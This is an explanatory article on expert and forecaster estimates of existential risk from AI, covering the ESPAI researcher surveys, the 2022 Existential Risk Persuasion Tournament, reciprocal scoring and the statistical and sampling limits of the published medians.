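# Expert opinion on existential risk from AI: who is asked, what they say and how much their medians can bear

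## What is being estimated, and who is asked

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently worse off in some comparably drastic way. Nobody has ever observed such an event, so estimates rely on opinion rather than a rate calculated from past cases. For more than a decade, researchers have run surveys and tournaments that ask knowledgeable people for a probability. The resulting figures, known in AI circles as P(doom), now appear regularly in news coverage and policy debates.

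Three such figures come up most often. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 5 percent among machine-learning researchers in a large survey in October 2023. The next wave of the survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave 10 percent, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, gave 0.38 percent.

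The highest figure is 26 times the lowest. Some of the gap is real disagreement, but some of it comes from differences in the questions. Survey respondents gave a probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date attached. The superforecasters gave a probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. The first event includes the second, so the same person could coherently answer 5 percent to the first question and 0.38 percent to the second, by putting the other 4.62 percentage points on disempowerment without extinction or on extinction after 2100.

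Wording can't be the whole story, though. AI experts in the superforecasters' own tournament answered the identical question, and their median was 3 percent.

### Four outcomes that are easy to run together

Writers on the subject use "catastrophe", "doom" and "extinction" loosely. Four terms need fixed meanings here.

- Extinction: the death of every human being.
- Permanent disempowerment: humanity survives but loses control of its future for good.
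- Existential catastrophe: extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
- Global catastrophe: an event, or a period of a few years, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die. This is a term from the forecasting studies. Rose Hadshar, in a post with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, gives the period as five years.

Suppose that by 2070 governments and companies have handed so many decisions to AI systems that people can never take them back, but everyone stays alive and healthy. This is permanent disempowerment, and also an existential catastrophe if the loss is bad enough, but it is neither extinction nor a global catastrophe. A researcher answering the survey question should count this future in her estimate, while a superforecaster answering the extinction question should leave it out. If instead someone used AI to help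 design a virus that killed a billion people in two years, and the rest recovered, that would be a global catastrophe but none of the other three.

The survey's phrase "similarly permanent and severe" leaves respondents to decide whether the comfortable, powerless life of 2070 is about as bad as extinction. Two researchers could expect the same future with the same confidence and give different numbers because one considers it worse. The answer is therefore partly a forecast and partly a value judgement, and the published median doesn't separate them.

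An estimate of "catastrophic" risk is hard to interpret without a threshold for what counts as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel rates the same items over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. A global catastrophe in the tournament's sense requires more than 800 million deaths, so the study's result is less alarming than it sounds beside the estimates above.

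### What a probability means for an event that can happen only once

A 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone in the next century is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim stated as a probability. It can't describe a frequency, as the one-in-six chance of rolling a six can, because the next century happens only once.

The textbook way to make a credence concrete is with a bet. Someone with a credence of 5 percent in rain tomorrow should think 5 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A bet on extinction doesn't work, because no one would be around to collect, so even someone 90 percent sure of it would have no reason to buy the ticket. It works better to compare the catastrophe with a random draw from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them red. If someone thinks an AI catastrophe is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball, her credence is 5 percent, and if she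 thinks it is less likely, her credence is lower.

A credence can be sincere and useful even if it rests on very little evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped found modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two remarks are consistent if the 10 percent is a credence and not a claim to have measured the chance. The December 2024 survey team gave a similar caution about its results, according to Portfolio, saying that even expert opinion is of uncertain accuracy for a risk without precedent.

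Credences have to obey the rules of probability. It is inconsistent to think that extinction by 2100 is more likely than extinction at any time, or that extinction is more likely than "extinction or disempowerment". Researchers can use these rules to identify some confused answers, but not to decide whether 0.38 percent or 10 percent is the better estimate, because both obey them.

### From many answers to one

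If five respondents answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent, the middle answer when they are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, here 81/5, or 16.2 percent. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the 25th percentile (about 1 percent in this example), and three quarters lie at or below the 75th (about 15 percent). The median is the 50th percentile.

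The five answers are invented, but their median and mean come from a real survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the median of 5 and mean of 16.2 from the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023. Both figures correctly summarize the same answers, so a headline writer who wants the more alarming one can use the mean.

The mean and the median are also sensitive to different changes. If the most worried of the five respondents moves from 60 to 99 percent, the mean rises to 24 and the median stays at 5. If instead only the middle respondent moves, from 5 to 10 percent, the median doubles while the mean rises slightly, to 17.2.

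Between the last two surveys, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent, but this seems to reflect only a small shift in answers. In 2023, 47 percent of those who answered the general question gave at least a 10 percent chance. In December 2024, 51 percent did, though that figure pools three wordings of the question, so the two aren't strictly comparable. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so once more than half gave 10 or above, the median moved straight from 5 to 10. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. It would be natural, but fairly misleading, to report that researchers had doubled their estimate of the risk.

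### How to mark a forecast

Two measures tell good forecasters from bad ones, and both need outcomes.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10 percent if about 10 percent of the events to which she gave that probability happened. Good forecasting requires calibration, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

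The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

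If people are still here in 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 5 percent chance will score 0.0025, and one who gave it 0.38 percent will score about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect. The second is slightly better, but an event with a 5 percent chance fails to happen 19 times out of 20, so survival would be only very weak evidence that 5 percent was too high. If people were extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Calibration is no easier to check. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a few hundred comparable questions, since at 0.38 percent only about one event in 263 happens, and there aren't that many comparable questions. Any evidence of skill has to come from other questions, mostly about nearer and more ordinary events, plus an argument that the skill carries over to extinction.

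### Who gets asked

Machine-learning researchers supply the most-quoted numbers. The 5 and 10 percent figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, who are expected to be familiar with the technology and how it has developed so far. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape what AI does. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented in the latest sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

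Superforecasters are skilled at estimating probabilities across subjects, but most have no special knowledge of AI. Their forecasts get attention because of what the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calls their "predictive accuracy over short time horizons". The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the 0.38 percent figure, brought them together with subject experts, had both groups forecast the same events, and rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy.

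AI-safety specialists and scholars of existential risk have spent the most time on the mechanisms of the risk, such as how a system might come to pursue goals its makers didn't intend, or why people might fail to shut it down. But they are a self-selected group. People who look into the danger early in their careers and conclude that it is negligible usually choose other work, so those who remain in the field lean towards worry for reasons unrelated to what they later learn.

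A survey of people with no claim to expertise shows how much selection can affect an average. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the audience answered a version of the ESPAI question. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers ESPAI surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and answer format and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

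Social scientists (economists, political scientists, historians of technology) know about how firms, governments and publics behave when a powerful technology arrives. Grace and colleagues say their own respondents may lack roughly this kind of knowledge, and it matters because a good part of the risk depends on whether states regulate, whether companies race and whether anyone hands over control to AI.

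The groups overlap. A safety researcher who publishes at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, can receive the ESPAI invitation, so survey results reported as "AI researchers think X" already include some specialists' answers.

### Two positions

One view is that these groups, despite their faults, are the best available judges. On this view, even if nobody can see clearly to 2100, people who know the technology or have a record of careful forecasting will do better than a minister or columnist guessing unaided, and somebody's guess will guide decisions either way. Grace and colleagues write that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth but are "one important piece of the puzzle". Results on short-range questions give the view some support. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts both substantially beat educated members of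 the public on 38 tournament questions that resolved by mid-2025.

The opposing view is that none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasts of this length, so their medians deserve very little weight. This could be true even if one group's forecasts are the best available, because the best available forecasts can still be poor. The superforecasters earned their name mostly on short-range questions, and Hadshar describes the evidence that their skill extends to AI or to long horizons as limited. On the same 38 questions they did no better overall than the subject experts, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Selecting the forecasters with the best scores so far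 therefore doesn't help in choosing between 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

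## What machine-learning researchers say

Both the 5 percent and the 10 percent median come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, so anyone relying on them should know who received the survey and who answered it. Grace and colleagues describe the October 2023 wave in most detail. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that this wave's questions are nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The search for respondents has changed mainly in scale.

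### From a conference paper to an answer

The team selected people by their publications rather than from a list of acknowledged experts. It collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. One co-authored paper on image recognition was enough to qualify, even for someone who had never thought about the future of AI. The earlier 2022 wave covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and it included only a random half of their authors because the team was sharing the addresses with another survey.

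The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the team offered $50 (or an equivalent gift to charity) to 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment came to nearly $190 an hour, which ought to attract some people who don't care about the subject. The team also sent at least four reminders. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 people answered at least one question before the survey closed on 24 October.

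To keep the questionnaire short, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the results for most questions rest on far fewer than 2,778 answers. AI Impacts thinks this explains why critics often misread the small number of answers to the extinction question as a sign that most respondents refused to answer it.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions of this kind. In one, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". All respondents received this question, and the 2023 analysis used 2,704 answers.

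Later in the survey, each person got one of three wordings of a more direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Half got the general wording, with no date and no stated cause, and this is the version behind the headlines. A quarter got a version about humans failing to control AI, and the remaining quarter a version limited to the next hundred years. (The medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.)

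The two types of question measure slightly different things. Only the five-outcome question is conditional on HLMI. Its "extremely bad" category also gives extinction only as an example, so someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship could reasonably put her probability in that category too.

### The four waves

| Wave | When | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" |
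|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | – | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | December | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | – |

The number of invitations for 2022 is estimated from 738 responses and a 17 percent response rate. The 15 percent response rate for 2023 excludes addresses that bounced, and including them would lower it to 14 percent.

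The bottom-right cell is empty because the Portfolio article that supplies most of the 2024 figures gives no median for "extremely bad" outcomes. The 10 percent median from December 2024 is for the general question about extinction or disempowerment, so it doesn't belong in that cell.

The three medians in the last column are identical, but other figures changed. Grace and colleagues report that the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and that the share of respondents giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. Researchers became, if anything, a little less worried, even though the date by which they collectively gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Some of the fall in worry may be an artefact. Only 73 percent of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95 percent in 2023, and if unworried respondents were more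 likely to drop out, the 2022 mean would have been too high.

In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016, the first wave of the survey, to 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023.

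On the general question, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and December 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The three wordings used in 2024 drew 1,489 answers in total, with a mean of 18.2 percent. According to Portfolio, 51 percent of these respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites an unnamed December 2024 survey of researchers that appears to be the same one. He gives 1, 10 and 25 percent as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That slightly overstates the disagreement, because at least three quarters of the respondents put the chance at 1 percent or more, so they mostly agree that the risk isn't negligible. But a quarter say 1 percent or less and a quarter say 25 percent or more, and it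 would be odd to treat either quarter's view as the field's.

The 2024 figures warrant more caution than the peer-reviewed 2023 figures. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, confirms the size of the analysed sample, but the risk figures come from press reports. AI Impacts also describes the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents in its previous wave.

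The team also invited some people by mistake. Removing their responses, nearly a quarter of the total, reduced the count from 2,052 to 1,580. The team was right to remove them, but the response rate among eligible researchers is uncertain unless the people invited by mistake responded at about the same rate as the others.

### Low response, self-selection and effective altruism

Scientific American published a critical article on the survey in January 2024, soon after the 2023 results appeared. Critics there and elsewhere object that too few people responded, that respondents selected themselves, and that the organisers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

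AI Impacts replies that a 15 percent response rate is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median rate of 26 percent, but lower rates for longer invitation lists, with about 10 percent expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. The rate is indeed ordinary, but the sample can still be biased. The low rate only makes the sample smaller if the 85 percent who didn't answer think like the 15 percent who did, and other surveys' similar rates don't show that they do.

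So the objection that matters is self-selection, and AI Impacts has several pieces of evidence on it.

Few unworried researchers could have quit the 2023 survey in irritation at its questions about human extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct question was less worried than everyone who answered it, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5 percent. This argument is much weaker for the 2022 result, since more than a quarter of those respondents never finished.

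Unworried researchers could also have ignored the survey if they had guessed its subject. The vague invitation made this harder, but it carried names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys that had received a lot of press. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and they could see no further than the third page, where extinction first comes up. AI Impacts adds that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. Authors from the four venues added in 2023, fewer of whom would have seen the survey before, also gave answers similar to those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors.

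Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84 percent. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link to opinions about HLMI, but there were two exceptions. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, though they were only about a tenth of either group. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would make the survey's risk figures too low.

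The most persuasive check, to my mind at least as a matter of design, would remove the suspected enthusiasts and see what is left.

AI Impacts tested the median by excluding everyone who had given even a moderate amount of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The remaining respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times, and their median was still 5 percent. Only 10.3 percent of all respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal", which gives a rough upper limit on the number of AI-safety specialists in the sample. The check works for the median but not for the mean. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the mean even if the median stayed the same.

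The surveys' links to effective altruism include funding as well as affiliations. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work on reducing AI risk, funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on this and then reintroduce the bias.

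This is a fair answer to the charge of bending results for a funder, but it doesn't address the milder possibility that organisers and funders share an outlook that shaped their choice of questions. As safeguards, the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and posted the anonymised data and full questionnaire, so a hostile reader can redo the analysis. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

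### How different would the missing researchers have to be?

None of these checks shows what non-respondents think. They are especially weak at correcting for the absence of researchers who have thought about AI risk, decided that it is nonsense and decline on principle to take part. Setting aside the enthusiasts' answers doesn't supply the missing ones. AI Impacts knows of a few such refusals and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that these researchers could make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though it doubts that the share is so high.

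Suppose the 10 percent figure is accurate and all these objectors would have answered close to zero. In 2023 they would have been 8.5 percent of the people contacted (a tenth of the 85 percent who didn't respond). Among respondents, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone other than the objectors resembled the respondents, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.58 × 0.915, or 53 percent. That is still more than half, so the median would stay at 5 percent or above, and AI Impacts is right that a boycott of this size wouldn't overturn the 2023 result.

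The December 2024 median is much more fragile. With a 10 percent response rate, the same boycott would cover 9 percent of those contacted. Only 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, and 0.51 × 0.91 is 46 percent, so the median would fall below 10 percent. It would probably return to 5 percent, as in 2023, when 47 percent of those asked the general question gave at least 10 percent.

Even without a boycott, the survey could overrepresent high estimates if people with low ones were slightly less inclined to respond. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an estimate of at least 5 percent, and 42 percent gave a lower one. If the population were evenly split, people with low estimates would have responded at 42/58, or about 72 percent, of the rate of the others. Industry researchers, women and the highly cited were less likely to respond by roughly this margin. There is no evidence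 that sceptics are equally reluctant, but no one has measured it. For the 2024 median, the corresponding figure is 49/51, or 96 percent, so a difference in willingness too small for any of AI Impacts' checks to detect would be enough to move it.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues that provides a loose outside check on ESPAI. Zhang's team asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 about the same five outcomes. About 20 percent of those contacted took part, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent. ESPAI surveys before and after found 5 percent in much the same population. Chance or timing could explain some of the difference, but it suggests that another competent survey would not necessarily arrive at 5 percent.

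Two other surveys of researchers didn't ask for a probability of extinction. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72 percent were optimistic about how AI would turn out and 17 percent were pessimistic. Both results fit the ESPAI finding that researchers are generally hopeful about AI but also somewhat worried.

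### Researchers inside the frontier companies

Many staff of the frontier companies are missing from the sample because their employers publish less than they used to, which has little to do with the staff's opinions. An engineer who spent all of 2023 training an unreleased model and put her name on no paper couldn't be invited in 2024, however much she knew. Industry researchers who are invited are also less likely to respond, perhaps because $50 means less to them.

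Surveying more people in industry might not change the headline median much. AI Impacts analyzed industry and academic respondents separately in 2023, and both groups had medians of at least 5 percent. But the industry group includes many people who don't work on the most advanced systems, so its median is weak evidence of what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers, from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Academics and researchers at the frontier companies disagreed mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves, which speeds up further improvement. The academics were more sceptical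 of explosive growth.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

ESPAI has asked respondents a similar question. It presents an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the same population put only a 20 percent chance on a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, and 80 percent on one within thirty. If frontier researchers expect faster acceleration than this, and if that would leave people less time to correct mistakes, adding more of these researchers to the sample would probably raise the risk estimates.

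But people at these companies may also have more faith in their own safety measures, and someone convinced the work will end in disaster has good reason to leave. Twenty-five interviews with prominent people can show that a divide exists, but not how big it is in either population.

The interviews also suggest that the sampling problem will get worse. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a growing share of the answers in surveys of published authors will come from people who haven't seen those systems.

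### The survey in which 3 percent named existential risk

The interviewees' most common worries were the concentration of power and AI progress accelerating behind closed doors. Portfolio describes a similar result from a much larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. The article doesn't identify the survey, but it is probably a 2025 one by O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts describes that survey as 53 percent larger than its own 2023 wave, which would make it about 4,250 people.

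The 3 percent is compatible with the ESPAI medians because the two surveys measure different things. The 3 percent is a share of people, while the 10 percent is the probability that the median respondent assigns. Critics of AI-risk arguments could fairly ask how a profession can give extinction a 10 percent chance and hardly ever bring it up, but a researcher can do both if another problem seems more pressing. She might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI eventually ends in extinction or disempowerment, and be nearly certain that deepfakes are damaging elections now. Asked for her main concern, she may well say deepfakes. She would then not be counted in the 3 percent, even though her estimate matches the ESPAI median.

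ESPAI respondents show the same pattern when they rate concerns instead of giving probabilities. In December 2024, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 percent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the figures were 46 and 43 percent. Misinformation thus ranks far above runaway AI even in the sample that produced the 10 percent median. As Grace and colleagues note about the 2023 ratings, such ratings don't show whether respondents rate a scenario highly because they think it would be terrible or because they think it is likely.

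The question format probably matters too. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, whereas ESPAI mentions extinction and asks for a number. Many respondents have hardly considered the matter before, and some may be coming up with an estimate on the spot. For them, the 3 percent is a better guide to what they worry about, because the 10 percent reflects what they say when asked directly for a number.

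AI Impacts has a low opinion of the O'Donovan survey's methods, citing a 4 percent response rate, an unclear process for choosing whom to invite, no reported effort to measure non-response bias, and the exclusion of about 20 percent of completed surveys. The low response rate is a real weakness. The complaint about exclusions is somewhat inconsistent, since the 2024 ESPAI wave dropped 23 percent of its own responses, although it had a clear reason for doing so. The two surveys' results don't conflict, so there is no need to discredit either.

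Other ESPAI answers are consistent with researchers taking the danger seriously without making it the focus of their work. In 2023, 54 percent called the problem of advanced AI doing "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In the same wave, 55 percent said people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70 percent wanted society to give AI-safety research higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016, and by December 2024 the figure was 72 percent.

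In December 2024, researchers were asked which speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. According to Portfolio, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent in a year. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted since 2024, as AI systems have improved a great deal. But the rise from 34 percent to more than half isn't a measured trend, because the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher can feel most hopeful about a slower world and still oppose a policy of slowing down, or the reverse.

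## What forecasters say in tournaments and panels

An ESPAI respondent spends about a quarter of an hour on the whole questionnaire and has nothing at stake in her answer about extinction. XPT participants had from June to October 2022 to work on their forecasts, had to defend them to people who disagreed, and could win money for doing so well. They still ended with two medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100, one about eight times the other. Even if the ESPAI medians are only hasty guesses, then, more time and better rewards did not produce an agreed estimate to replace them.

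### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters with help from Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. It found 80 experts by advertising and approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. (Hadshar gives the two numbers the other way round, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been 89 superforecasters rather than 80.) Most of the experts specialised in fields other than AI, such as biological or nuclear risk. Only about 30 were AI experts, and their 3 percent median for extinction comes from 29 answers.

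The experts weren't representative of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted from the full results that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective-altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suspects that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more easily convinced of the risk. Nobody has tested this, but the share of experts who had attended a meetup is a reason to think that their medians are higher than their colleagues' would be.

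The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams to discuss the questions and revise their answers. In later stages, superforecasters and experts came together, and teams could read each other's arguments. Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main reasons for high and low forecasts. To earn a bonus, a participant had to write persuasive rationales and accurately predict other participants' forecasts.

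### Paying people to predict each other

Paying for accuracy works only when a question resolves fairly soon, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method, which splits forecasters with strong track records into two independent groups and pays each person more the closer their forecast comes to the other group's median.

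Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters rewarded for matching one another's answers have reason to give their best estimate of the truth, provided each believes the others are competent and careful. Two people who can't communicate but must give the same answer need one that both can find independently, and the best available estimate of the truth is such an answer. The method may still seem to reward guessing what is fashionable. Karger and colleagues acknowledge its resemblance to a newspaper contest that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

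They illustrate the weak point with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if all three answers match. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick web search might give 100 million, and serious modelling might give 500 million. If all three answer zero, none of them gains by switching alone, so they have no reason to do more work. The same is true at 100 million. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they must do it too, because that is the only way to match her. This also requires everyone to believe that people who do the work will reach the same answer, which would be hard to believe about AI extinction.

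In the general model, a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best estimate of the truth is T, and she expects the others' answers to average O. If she gives weight α to the truth and π to the prize, and her losses are proportional to the squared distances of her answer from T and O, her best answer is (αT + πO)/(α + π). Karger and colleagues assume that everyone receives an independent and unbiased signal about the truth. Her own signal is then also her best guess at the others' average, so T equals O and she reports what she believes.

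If she believes the probability is 5 percent but expects the others to average 0.4 percent, she reports 2.7 percent when she gives the prize and the truth equal weight. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she reports 0.86 percent.

A shared bias is harder to notice. If everyone's evidence is off by the same amount in the same direction, the median will be off by that amount too, but forecasters who report honestly can still predict one another as well as before, earn excellent scores and win prizes.

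Karger and colleagues discuss four ways people might depart from honest forecasting. One is the case above, where a forecaster expects her colleagues to be biased. They think this is unlikely if everyone has a strong track record. A forecaster might also know something the other team doesn't, in which case she would earn more by ignoring it. They propose large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams don't help with what a researcher has seen of an unreleased model inside her company, since no outsider could find that by searching. People might also be lazy, which organisers can discourage by requiring visible contributions. Finally, friends on opposite teams might agree on their answers in advance, which organisers can discourage by keeping team membership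 anonymous.

Reciprocal scoring has done well in one fair-sized test. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked people on Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants, to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, the reciprocal scoring group competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. On a more demanding measure that used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than rewards for accuracy.

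People paid to predict superforecasters' forecasts worked about as hard, and did about as well, as people paid to predict the events themselves. But these questions resolved in less than four weeks, and the superforecasters were much more accurate than anyone else, with a median of −0.87, so predicting their forecasts was a good way to predict the outcomes. Nobody knows whether that holds for questions about 2100.

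In XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Only these predictions counted towards the reciprocal score, so a person who believed 5 percent had no reason to lower her own answer to 2.7 percent. But she also earned nothing directly for getting her own answer right. The published medians summarise people's own forecasts. Hadshar calls them incentivised, which is true only in the sense that the money gave people a reason to study the questions and each other.

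### What superforecasters and AI experts answered

These are the median forecasts for AI risk. XPT counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI-caused extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
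| AI-caused extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

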